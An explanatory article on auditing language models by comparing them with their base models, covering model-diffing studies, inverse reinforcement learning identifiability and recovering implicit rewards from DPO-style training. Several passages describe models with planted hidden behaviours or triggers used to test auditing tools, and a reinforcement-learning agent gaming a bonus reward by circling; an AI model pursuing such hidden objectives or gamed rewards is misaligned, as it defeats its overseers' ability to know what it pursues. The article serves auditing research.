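# Inferring a Model's Training Objective by Comparing Differently Trained Models

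## What is being inferred, and what an auditor can compare

Companies that release language models rarely disclose everything they trained the models on, or what they rewarded them for. Researchers can infer some of this by comparing models whose training differs in a known way. Most often they compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a general model to a use such as chat or coding.

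In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on synthetic documents full of false facts about baking cakes. They then gave an auditing agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 the original model, the fine-tuned model and a summary of how the two networks' internal activity differed on ordinary web text. The agent had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning without any hint about the documents. It answered that the model specialised in technical culinary instruction, with an emphasis on scientific cooking terms. This answer scored 3 out of 5 because it identified the topic but few of the planted facts.

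Minder and colleagues repeated this with 33 fine-tuned models. The agent with the summary, allowed five prompts per pair of models, found the broad purpose for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the two models found it for 39%, even with fifty prompts. Details were much harder to find. The agent with the summary scored 4 points or more on 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent did so on 1%.

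"What the fine-tuning was for" can mean several things, however, and they are easier to separate with some idea of how training works.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reward models

A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the weights to raise or lower. In pretraining, the objective is prediction accuracy. Developers run the network over a very large body of text and repeatedly make small changes to the weights to lower the average of −log p(next token | preceding text), which makes the tokens that actually came next more probable. The resulting model continues text well, but it may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer.

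Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, called the base model, which may be a freshly pretrained network or a finished chatbot. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the responses they want and train the model to predict them token by token, the same objective used in pretraining. The model tends to pick up whatever the examples have in common, whether or not the developers intended it.

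In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For code, the reward function can be a program that runs tests. Helpfulness has no such test, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns scores r such that the probability of someone preferring response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%.

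In a common version, training then raises the average of

r(response) − β · log( π(response) / π_ref(response) ).

Here π is the policy, the probabilities with which the model picks its responses, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, and β sets its strength.

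### Four things one may try to infer

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on 20,000 recipes. It then has the model write recipes and trains it with reinforcement learning, using a reward model to score them. Nobody has noticed that the score depends almost entirely on length.

| Target | In the recipe model |
|---|---|
| Training data | 20,000 recipes, plus prompts asking for more |
| Kind of training | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
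| Reward function | A score that rises with length |
| Learned goal | Open: length, number of steps, caution, or nothing that deserves the name |

An auditor who finds that "simmer" and "tablespoon" have become more probable learns something about the training data but nothing about length. Finding that the recipes have doubled in length gives a clue to the reward, but supervised fine-tuning on long-winded recipes would produce the same change with no reward involved. Even knowing the exact reward function would not be enough to identify the learned goal, meaning what the trained model pursues. Long recipes tend to have more steps and more safety warnings, so a model that pursued any one of these (length, steps or warnings) could have scored well in training. The difference between such models might show only when someone asked for, say, a one-line text message.

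In real models too, an auditor can identify what a model learned without correctly identifying its training data. One of the 33 models that Minder and colleagues audited, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, was fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers but acquired a preference for cats. The agent described it as a model fine-tuned on cat- and pet-centred content. This answer received full marks because it was graded on identifying the preference, even though it was wrong about the training data.

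The literature often uses "finetuning objective" to mean the subject matter of the data. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) claims in its subtitle that differences in output scores reveal fine-tuning objectives, but its method returns a list of tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. Such a list could well expose the recipes, but would expose the reward for length indirectly at best. Most work on inferring the reward itself is in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. This is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

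### Why compare two models

Anyone who studies the recipe model alone will find plenty of oddities, and most of them will have come with the base model. A comparison removes these by subtraction. Kocher and colleagues do this with logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before they become probabilities. For a token v after a text x, they compute

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model.

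After "The weather today is", both models give "sunny" a high score, so the difference is close to zero. A modest rise in the score for "cake" stands out in the comparison, even though neither model would be likely to write it there. Kocher and colleagues hypothesise that what remains after the subtraction will be small enough to read, because fine-tuning typically uses a small fraction of pretraining's computation and so probably reweights existing behaviour more than it creates new behaviour. This hypothesis is less safe for developers who spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

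Comparing models also takes less foresight than designing an ordinary test. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations measure only what their designers thought to measure.

The most direct evidence that the second model helps comes from Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*. The company's interpretability team altered models' responses in small ways: about 10% more words, two spaces of indentation in Python code instead of the usual four, or the opposite of the model's usual way of typesetting mathematics. Each change applied only under some condition, such as when the prompt mentioned an animal. One auditing agent could sample text from both the altered and unaltered models, while a near-identical agent could sample only from the altered one. The agent with both models almost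 always scored higher. In one indentation test, it noticed the indentation but not the link to animals. The agent with one model reported that the model named all its dogs and cats Barnaby. The altered model may well do this, but the unaltered model presumably does too. The team chose subtle changes because agents with one model often caught the blatant ones.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model can miss behavior they share. If the base model already flattered its users and the fine-tuned model flatters them just as much, the comparison will reveal neither the flattery nor whatever reward produced it. The differences it does reveal can include by-products of training. When the DeepMind team compared Google's Gemma 2 9B with a version that other researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman, their agent found several differences that seemed real on a spot check, such as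 shorter answers and less formatting, but missed the assumption about gender.

Programmers have long used "diff" tools, which list the lines that changed between two versions of a program so that reviewers can read only those lines. *A "diff" tool for AI* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of 50 changed lines out of a million. According to a 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group, first posed the same task for neural networks in 2018. The team hoped that auditors could review a new model by looking at how it differs from one already in use. The phrase "model diffing" became public in November 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a write-up of the ideas of the team's leader. There it refers to systematically comparing models in terms of high-level concepts, which could also track how a single model changes during training.

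People have since used the term in two ways. LessWrong's *Model Diffing* page notes a narrow sense, the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a network, while Kempf and colleagues and the DeepMind team also apply the term to comparisons of text alone. The analogy with software is loose. A software diff is complete and a programmer can read it, whereas the equivalent for a network is a long list of small changes to weights. In the MIT thesis *Learning to Interpret Language Model Diffs*, Goel describes these changes as meaningful but often difficult to interpret.

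### What the auditor can see

An outsider auditing a closed commercial model often has only sampled text. The DeepMind agent also works from sampled text. It writes its own prompts, draws up to five responses at a time from both models, and has ten turns to find a difference and check it.

Next-token probabilities carry more information than sampled text. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" in an unrelated sentence from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A person reading samples would probably never notice this hundredfold rise. Some services report probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, which would hide this change but can still be enough for other purposes. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) concerns an auditor who suspects that someone has slipped biased content into the fine-tuning data for one task. The auditor can query the base and fine-tuned models but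 cannot see their weights, their internal states or the fine-tuning data. The first stage of the method looks for the affected task and can work with just the five most likely tokens at each position. The auditor also has a list of candidate tasks that is assumed to include the right one, which helps considerably.

Activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, are normally available only to people who hold the weights or have the developer's cooperation. Anyone with the weights can compute everything mentioned so far, and can also intervene, for example by suppressing part of the internal activity and watching what happens to the output. Developers usually keep intermediate checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), discusses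 an exception, the Pythia models, whose checkpoints and training text are both public.

The names for these levels vary between papers. *Localize-and-Detect* calls access to output probabilities black-box, while *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) calls access to logits grey-box, so a "black-box" result in one paper may need more access than a "black-box" result in another.

More access to a model has not reliably led to better answers. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* reports that a method using only logits recovered planted facts word for word, including numbers and names, while the activation method of Minder and colleagues recovered only the rough subject. In *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing tools on models with planted behaviours, the best tools that only exchanged text with the model beat the tools that read its activations. The weights determine the text, so the internals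 hold at least as much information as the text. Tools for reading internals are probably still poor at extracting it.

### Which models to compare

An auditor comparing a model before and after training has to choose the "before" model. For the recipe model, it could be the chat model that the company started from or the pretrained network underneath it. With the pretrained network, the difference also includes all of the chat training. Minder and colleagues tried both options on models with planted false facts, and their agent did about equally well with either. They take this as a sign that narrow fine-tuning leaves an unusually strong signal that masks the effects of chat training. They found that broad chat tuning by itself left few or no traces. The 91% therefore applies to models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject and is little evidence of how well the method would work on an ordinary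 commercial release.

A series of checkpoints can show when something appeared, which helps tie it to the data or reward in use at the time. Matching features across checkpoints is difficult because a network may represent the same concept differently at different points in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) addresses this by learning one shared set of features for several checkpoints at once. Researchers who also have the training data for each stage can separate the effect of new text from the effect of changed weights, as a later Transformer Circuits Thread note does for models with hidden triggers.

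Researchers can also train several models themselves and vary one thing at a time. This gives the strongest evidence that a particular difference in training caused a particular difference in the model, and it provides known answers for checking a method. Training models of realistic size this way is expensive. Barez and colleagues highlight one project that trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text and showed that filtering can remove selected hazardous knowledge.

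Subtraction removes the least when the models are unrelated, with different developers and architectures, because they share the least. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) still found interpretable differences between such models. One was a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with no match in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, that controls whether the model repeats the Chinese government's position on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. In the accompanying post for Anthropic, they add that the method does not show whether the developer trained for such a feature deliberately or it emerged unintentionally from the data.

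## What behaviour alone reveals about a reward function

An auditor who knew exactly what a model would do in every situation still could not work out which reward produced that behaviour, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. Most of the research establishing this used small, idealised problems, such as an agent moving around a grid, where one can calculate exactly how much uncertainty remains and what further evidence would resolve it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could infer a cost function from the optimal way to control a system. Economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s.

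### The inverse problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s,a,s′) for each such step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less. The total, called the return, is

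r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now is worth 0.81 today. An optimal policy makes the expected return as high as possible. For a language model, the state can be the text so far and the action the next token.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem: given an environment and an optimal policy, find the reward. They characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, R is a list with one number per state, and a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

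(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The matrices P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the return from each state under the policy. Each inequality therefore requires the policy's action to lead somewhere at least as valuable as action a does.

Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities, and any of them could be the true one. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. To choose one, they suggest picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a reasonable tie-breaker, but the agent's actual reward need not have this property.

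The formulation also assumes that the agent is optimal. If a trained model is not optimal, or its learned goal differs from its reward, the reward that best explains its behaviour will not be the one its developers used.

### Why many rewards fit

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three causes of ambiguity in inferring a reward function from behaviour. One is that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so no observation of the agent's behaviour can rule it out.

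Another ambiguity is the choice of units. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, changes no decision in any environment. For four states, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) are equivalent to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Amin and Singh regard these as two notations for one reward, so this ambiguity is harmless.

The more serious cause is that the observed choices may not distinguish between two different rewards. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x gives a reward, or perhaps another square, y, gives a smaller one, which the agent collects whenever a shortest path to x passes through y. Both explanations predict the same route from every starting point. The same problem arises with length and number of steps in the recipe model.

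### Potential shaping

Rewards that look very different can produce the same behaviour. This finding came from work on bonus rewards, which engineers often add to help an agent learn faster but which can backfire. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

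Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Choose any number Φ(s), called the potential, for each state, and replace the reward R with

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains something for entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving.

An agent moves between two states, A and B, and a goal that it cannot leave. From A it can stay put or move to B. From B it can stay put, go back to A or enter the goal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(B) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. In the table, the value of a move is the return from making it and then acting optimally.

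| Move | R | R′ | Value under R | Value under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | 0.90 | −4.10 |
| B to A | 0 | −5 | 0.81 | −4.19 |
| B to goal | 1 | 1 − 5 = −4 | 1.00 | −4.00 |

Under both rewards the agent should go from A to B and then to the goal. Someone who saw only R′ would probably guess that the agent was trying to reach B and avoid the goal, since reaching B gives a reward of 4.5 and entering the goal gives −4. But an agent that stays in B loses 0.5 at every step, a discounted total of 5, so it loses less by entering the goal. Circling between A and B earns nothing, because the agent gains 4.5 on entering B and loses 5 one step later, which is worth 4.5 after discounting by 0.9.

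The same cancellation happens in general. Each step adds γΦ(s′), and the next step, after discounting, subtracts the same amount. Over a whole path, only −Φ(starting state) remains, whatever the agent does. The value of every action in a state therefore shifts by the same amount. In B, for example, every value falls by 5, as the last two columns show.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than positive rescaling combined with shaping may make the resulting policy suboptimal for the original reward.

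### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function f of the reward and describes the source's ambiguity by the changes to the reward that leave f's output unchanged. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), even unlimited data from that source cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂.

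| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisily optimal policy, with a known noise level | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of behaviour | Changes to the reward for impossible steps |
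| Noiseless comparisons of pieces of behaviour | Changes to the reward for impossible steps, positive rescaling, and in some environments more |

The noisily optimal agent in the second row picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Its mistakes are informative because their frequency depends on the size of the rewards. In state B of the example, entering the goal is worth 0.1 more than staying. With β = 10, the agent enters the goal e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as often as it stays. If all rewards doubled, the ratio would be e² ≈ 7.4. A perfectly optimal agent would enter the goal every time in both cases, so an observer could not tell the two reward functions apart.

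Noise helps with comparisons for the same reason. The comparisons in the third row follow the logistic formula for reward models, so the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two scores are. Skalse and colleagues caution that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having enough data to know the probability of each choice.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues represent a use as another function, g, and the data are sufficient for that use if any two rewards that give the same f also give the same g. Training a new agent in the same environment requires only a reward with the right optimal policy, which most of the data sources they studied provide. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because a ranking of outcomes does not show which gambles are worth taking. Skalse and Abate (2024) add, in *Partial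 Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a wrong reward can still be useful for imitating an agent, but understanding the agent's motives requires the right one.

Prediction in a new environment is much harder. Suppose a lever leads to a left room or a right room with equal probability. Rewards of 0 for the left room and 2 for the right average 1, and so do rewards of 100 and −98, so an agent deciding whether to pull the lever behaves identically in both cases. If someone then repairs the lever so that it always leads to the right room, pulling it gains the agent 2 under the first set of rewards and loses it 98 under the second.

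Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a large class of data sources, the data place essentially no constraint on the expected reward wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. The theorem assumes that the reward can depend on where an action leads. If it can depend only on the state and the action, this source of ambiguity disappears, though shaping can still create difficulties. An auditor who wants to know how a model will act in circumstances unlike its training faces this kind of problem.

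### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues want a reward that predicts behaviour under changed conditions, and they show when one can find it. Their agent receives, besides its reward, a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. It therefore favours better actions without ruling any out. Suppose an observer knows its policy π perfectly. The observer can still assign any number v(s) to each state, and exactly one reward will both produce π and make v(s) the value of being in state s:

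f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over where the action may lead. (For language models, a log-ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities plays the part of the first term.)

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per state.

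A second agent with the same reward can supply the missing information if it has a different discount factor or acts in a sufficiently different environment. If we keep the R′ values from the shaped example but lower γ to 0.5, the two rewards lead to different behaviour in B. Under the original reward R, the agent still enters the goal, because entering immediately is worth 1 and waiting a step first is worth only 0.5. Under R′, entering the goal still gives a return of −4, but staying in B forever now gives −(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = −1, so the agent stays. An observer who sees the agent's behaviour at both discount factors can therefore tell R from R′.

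The value of an action combines its immediate reward with the value of where it leads. Changing the discount factor changes only the weight of the future, so an observer can separate these two parts by comparing agents that share a reward function but have different discount factors. Cao and colleagues prove that two such agents' policies determine the reward up to an added constant, provided the actions differ enough in where they lead. If every action in a state had the same consequences, the second agent would not help. When the condition is barely met, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. If no reward fits both agents, at least one assumption about them is wrong.

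Amin and Singh go further and let the observer design the environments. If any transition probabilities are allowed, their method proceeds in two stages:

1. The observer pairs up the states. In each state of a pair, the agent can stay or move to the other one, which reveals which of the two has the higher reward. One environment can test every pair at once and halve the candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst.
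2. In every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. The observer adjusts α until the agent is nearly indifferent, which places that state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

The number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the accuracy. About thirty would be enough for 1,024 states and an accuracy of 0.001.

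Few real experimenters have that much control. For an observer who can choose from only a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh suggest always choosing the one guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining candidate reward functions, whatever the agent does. They tested this on simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which the observer could only move walls. One square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. In their earlier example with squares x and y, the observer can move the walls and learn that the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. This shows that y gives a reward and limits how much smaller that reward can be than x's.

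Both results require the agent to work out a new optimal policy for each environment. A person or a mouse may do this, but a model with fixed weights does so only to the extent that it has learned to plan. Giving one model new prompts reveals more of a single policy. A second model, trained on the same reward under different conditions, is a closer equivalent to a second environment.

### Agents of unknown rationality

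Everything so far assumes the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. People systematically make suboptimal choices, and a trained model may too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe this link as a planner, p, which takes a reward R and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy π and must find a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

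Without further assumptions, any reward will do. Whatever R is, there is a planner that ignores it and always returns π. The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner always returns π.
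- The reward is 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations is little longer than a description of π. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because running any compatible planner on its paired reward function produces π.

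A sensible explanation can also be reversed. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p flips the sign of its reward and then does what p does. A model that writes long recipes may be good at pursuing length, or it may be pursuing brevity and choosing the worst action every time. The two descriptions are almost equally long, so we cannot choose between them by preferring the simpler one. Counting running time as well as program length does not help, nor does requiring only the planner or only the reward to be simple.

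Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is far from the simplest. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it affects what they will pay for wine less. Views of what is rational also differ between cultures, and even within the same person from one occasion to another. This part of the argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. The shortest program for someone's behaviour might well contain something like their real preferences and biases. Even then, the absurd explanations and the reversed one would be nearly as simple, so simplicity alone would be a poor way to choose between them.

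"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible reward or a roughly rational agent, and that observation cannot supply them. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

An appendix to the paper considers looking inside the agent. In its example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, her opponent Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. Calling makes sense if she wants to win money and judges her chances from the cards, or if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and judges from his confidence that he will. These explanations involve different algorithms, because one estimates the odds from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. Someone who could read Alice's algorithm could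 tell which she was using, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest. The internals of a neural network do not come with names, so an auditor would first have to establish what they mean.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, replied by asking how little one needs to assume. They first assume that the agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still permits the reversed explanation, so they add one of two other assumptions. The observer may assume that the agent is close to optimal, which rules out an agent that consistently does the worst thing for its reward. Or the observer may know the reward in some tasks, learn from those how the agent plans, and use this to infer the reward in the rest.

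The impossibility result does not obviously rule out either method, but the experiments were less encouraging. Shah and colleagues simulated agents on a grid with biases such as overconfidence, short-sightedness and an attraction to nearby rewards, and trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this worsened the results far more than learning the bias improved them. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, inference would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

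*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) specifies in advance that an agent may have false beliefs or discount the future inconsistently, then infers its beliefs, biases and preferences together from its actions in a small grid world. A few actions often fit several sets of preferences, but the method can rank the possible explanations by plausibility.

For trained models, knowing some of the rewards is the easier assumption to satisfy, because researchers can train models on rewards they choose and observe how training turns each reward into behaviour. Whether their findings apply to another developer's model depends on how similar the training was.

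### When the model of the agent is slightly wrong

In practice, any assumption about how an agent plans will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much that error distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate examined the three most common assumptions: that the agent is optimal, that it is noisily optimal, and that it maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Inference under each assumption is robust to some kinds of error, but even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or the assumed consequences of actions can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

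In the earlier example, suppose the agent's true reward is R′ and its discount factor is 0.9, so it moves from B to the goal. An observer who believes the discount factor is 0.87 would expect an agent with reward R′ to stay in B, since staying forever would give a return of −0.5/0.13 ≈ −3.85 and entering the goal gives −4. When the agent enters the goal, the observer therefore rules out the true reward. With a potential of 1,000 instead of 5, an observer who believed the discount factor was 0.89 would have made the same mistake.

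*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming that an agent is rational can produce a worse estimate of its reward function than ignoring its behaviour and keeping one's initial guess. A correct model of the agent's irrationality makes the behaviour more informative, because the agent's errors depend on its reward function.

For a trained model, some of these quantities are settings of the training run, such as the discount factor and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The developer can look them up, while an outside auditor usually has to guess.

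## What a model before and after training reveals about its reward

In reinforcement learning, the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model stops a language model from always giving its highest-scoring response. Its probabilities therefore carry information about the size of the rewards as well as their order, much as a noisily optimal agent's mistakes do. If training reached its optimum, the reward of every response can be calculated from the trained and reference models' probabilities and the strength of the penalty, up to an unknown constant added to all rewards for the same prompt.

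### From the reward to the trained model

For a prompt x, training looks for the probabilities π(y|x) of the possible responses y that maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

where the sum runs over all responses. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the optimum in three steps:

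1. Since r = β log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm: J(π) = −β Σ π log( π / [π_ref · exp(r/β)] ).
2. The product in square brackets does not generally add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), turns it into a probability distribution, π*.
3. In terms of π*, the objective is J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is at its highest, zero, only when π = π*.

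The optimum is therefore

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward makes a response e ≈ 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) traces the formula to work by Ziebart in 2010.

### Back to the reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

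r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

An auditor can compute the first term but not the second, because Z(x) depends on the reward. Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so the second term cancels when the auditor subtracts one response's reward from another's. The auditor can't recover that term from the two models, because adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(5/β), which leaves the trained probabilities unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for a given β, among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has a second term of zero. That reward is β log(π/π_ref), the implicit reward.

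This is much less ambiguity than inverse reinforcement learning usually leaves, partly because the formula treats a whole response as one action. If the reward can arrive token by token, potential shaping again becomes a source of ambiguity. An auditor could then work out how much more reward one recipe received than another, but not whether the extra reward was for its introduction or its last line.

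Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to build a training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), that needs no separate reward model. DPO takes pairs of responses that people have compared and adjusts the language model until its implicit reward predicts their choices.

### An example with three answers

Suppose the recipe model can answer a request for pancakes with a short recipe (A), a medium one (B) or a long one (C).

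| Answer | Reference probability | Trained probability | Log-ratio | Implicit reward, β = 0.1 | Implicit reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 | −0.09 | −0.46 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

With β = 0.1, the reward for C was about 0.09 higher than for B and 0.18 higher than for A. Rewards of 4.91 for A, 5 for B and 5.09 for C would have produced the same model.

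With β = 0.5, every difference is five times as large, but the order and relative spacing of the answers stay the same. An outsider could easily misjudge β by this factor, since Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

Stopping training early has a similar effect. Suppose β is 0.1 and training stops when the differences between the log-ratios are half their final size. The probabilities are then about 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34, the same as complete training on the same rewards would give with β = 0.2. An auditor who used the true β of 0.1 would underestimate every reward difference by half.

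Early stopping can also distort the spacing. In simple gradient training that adjusts one score per answer, the scores of already common answers change faster. After a small first step in this example, the gap between A and B would look about 2.6 times as large as the gap between B and C, although the true gaps are equal.

In the half-trained model, A and C are equally likely even though C has the highest reward. With β = 0.4, even a fully trained model would choose A more often than C. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the trained model's log-odds between two responses equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. Someone who saw only the trained model could therefore be wrong about which response has the higher reward.

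### What the training must have been like

The formula assumes that training reached the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, as optimising this objective only approximately. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At every distance from the reference model, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. So PPO cannot have reached the optimum in that experiment, though this was one small model and the result may depend on tuning.

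Some developers omit the penalty, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent projects that improved performance without it. When β = 0, the optimal model gives all the probability to the highest-scoring response, even if another scores almost as high. The log-ratios of a real model trained this way depend largely on how long training ran and how quickly each response's probability changed.

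The auditor also needs the right reference model. Suppose a pretrained network gave the pancake answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, supervised fine-tuning changed these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and reinforcement learning changed them back. An auditor who compared the final model with the pretrained network would see no difference and wrongly conclude that all three answers earned the same reward.

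If a model goes through two stages of reinforcement learning, each using the previous model as its reference, the overall log-ratio is r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ plus a constant. The auditor can recover this sum, but needs a copy of the model from between the stages to separate the two rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. If the second stage instead keeps the original reference model and reaches its optimum, the first reward has no effect on the final model, because the optimum does not depend on where training started.

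Finally, the auditor has to be able to measure the probabilities of the responses of interest. If training raises a response's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, its implied reward with β = 0.1 is 0.69 higher than that of a response whose probability did not change. This difference is nearly four times the gap between A and C, but an auditor relying on samples would almost certainly never see the response, and an auditor with access to probabilities would have to think of it first.

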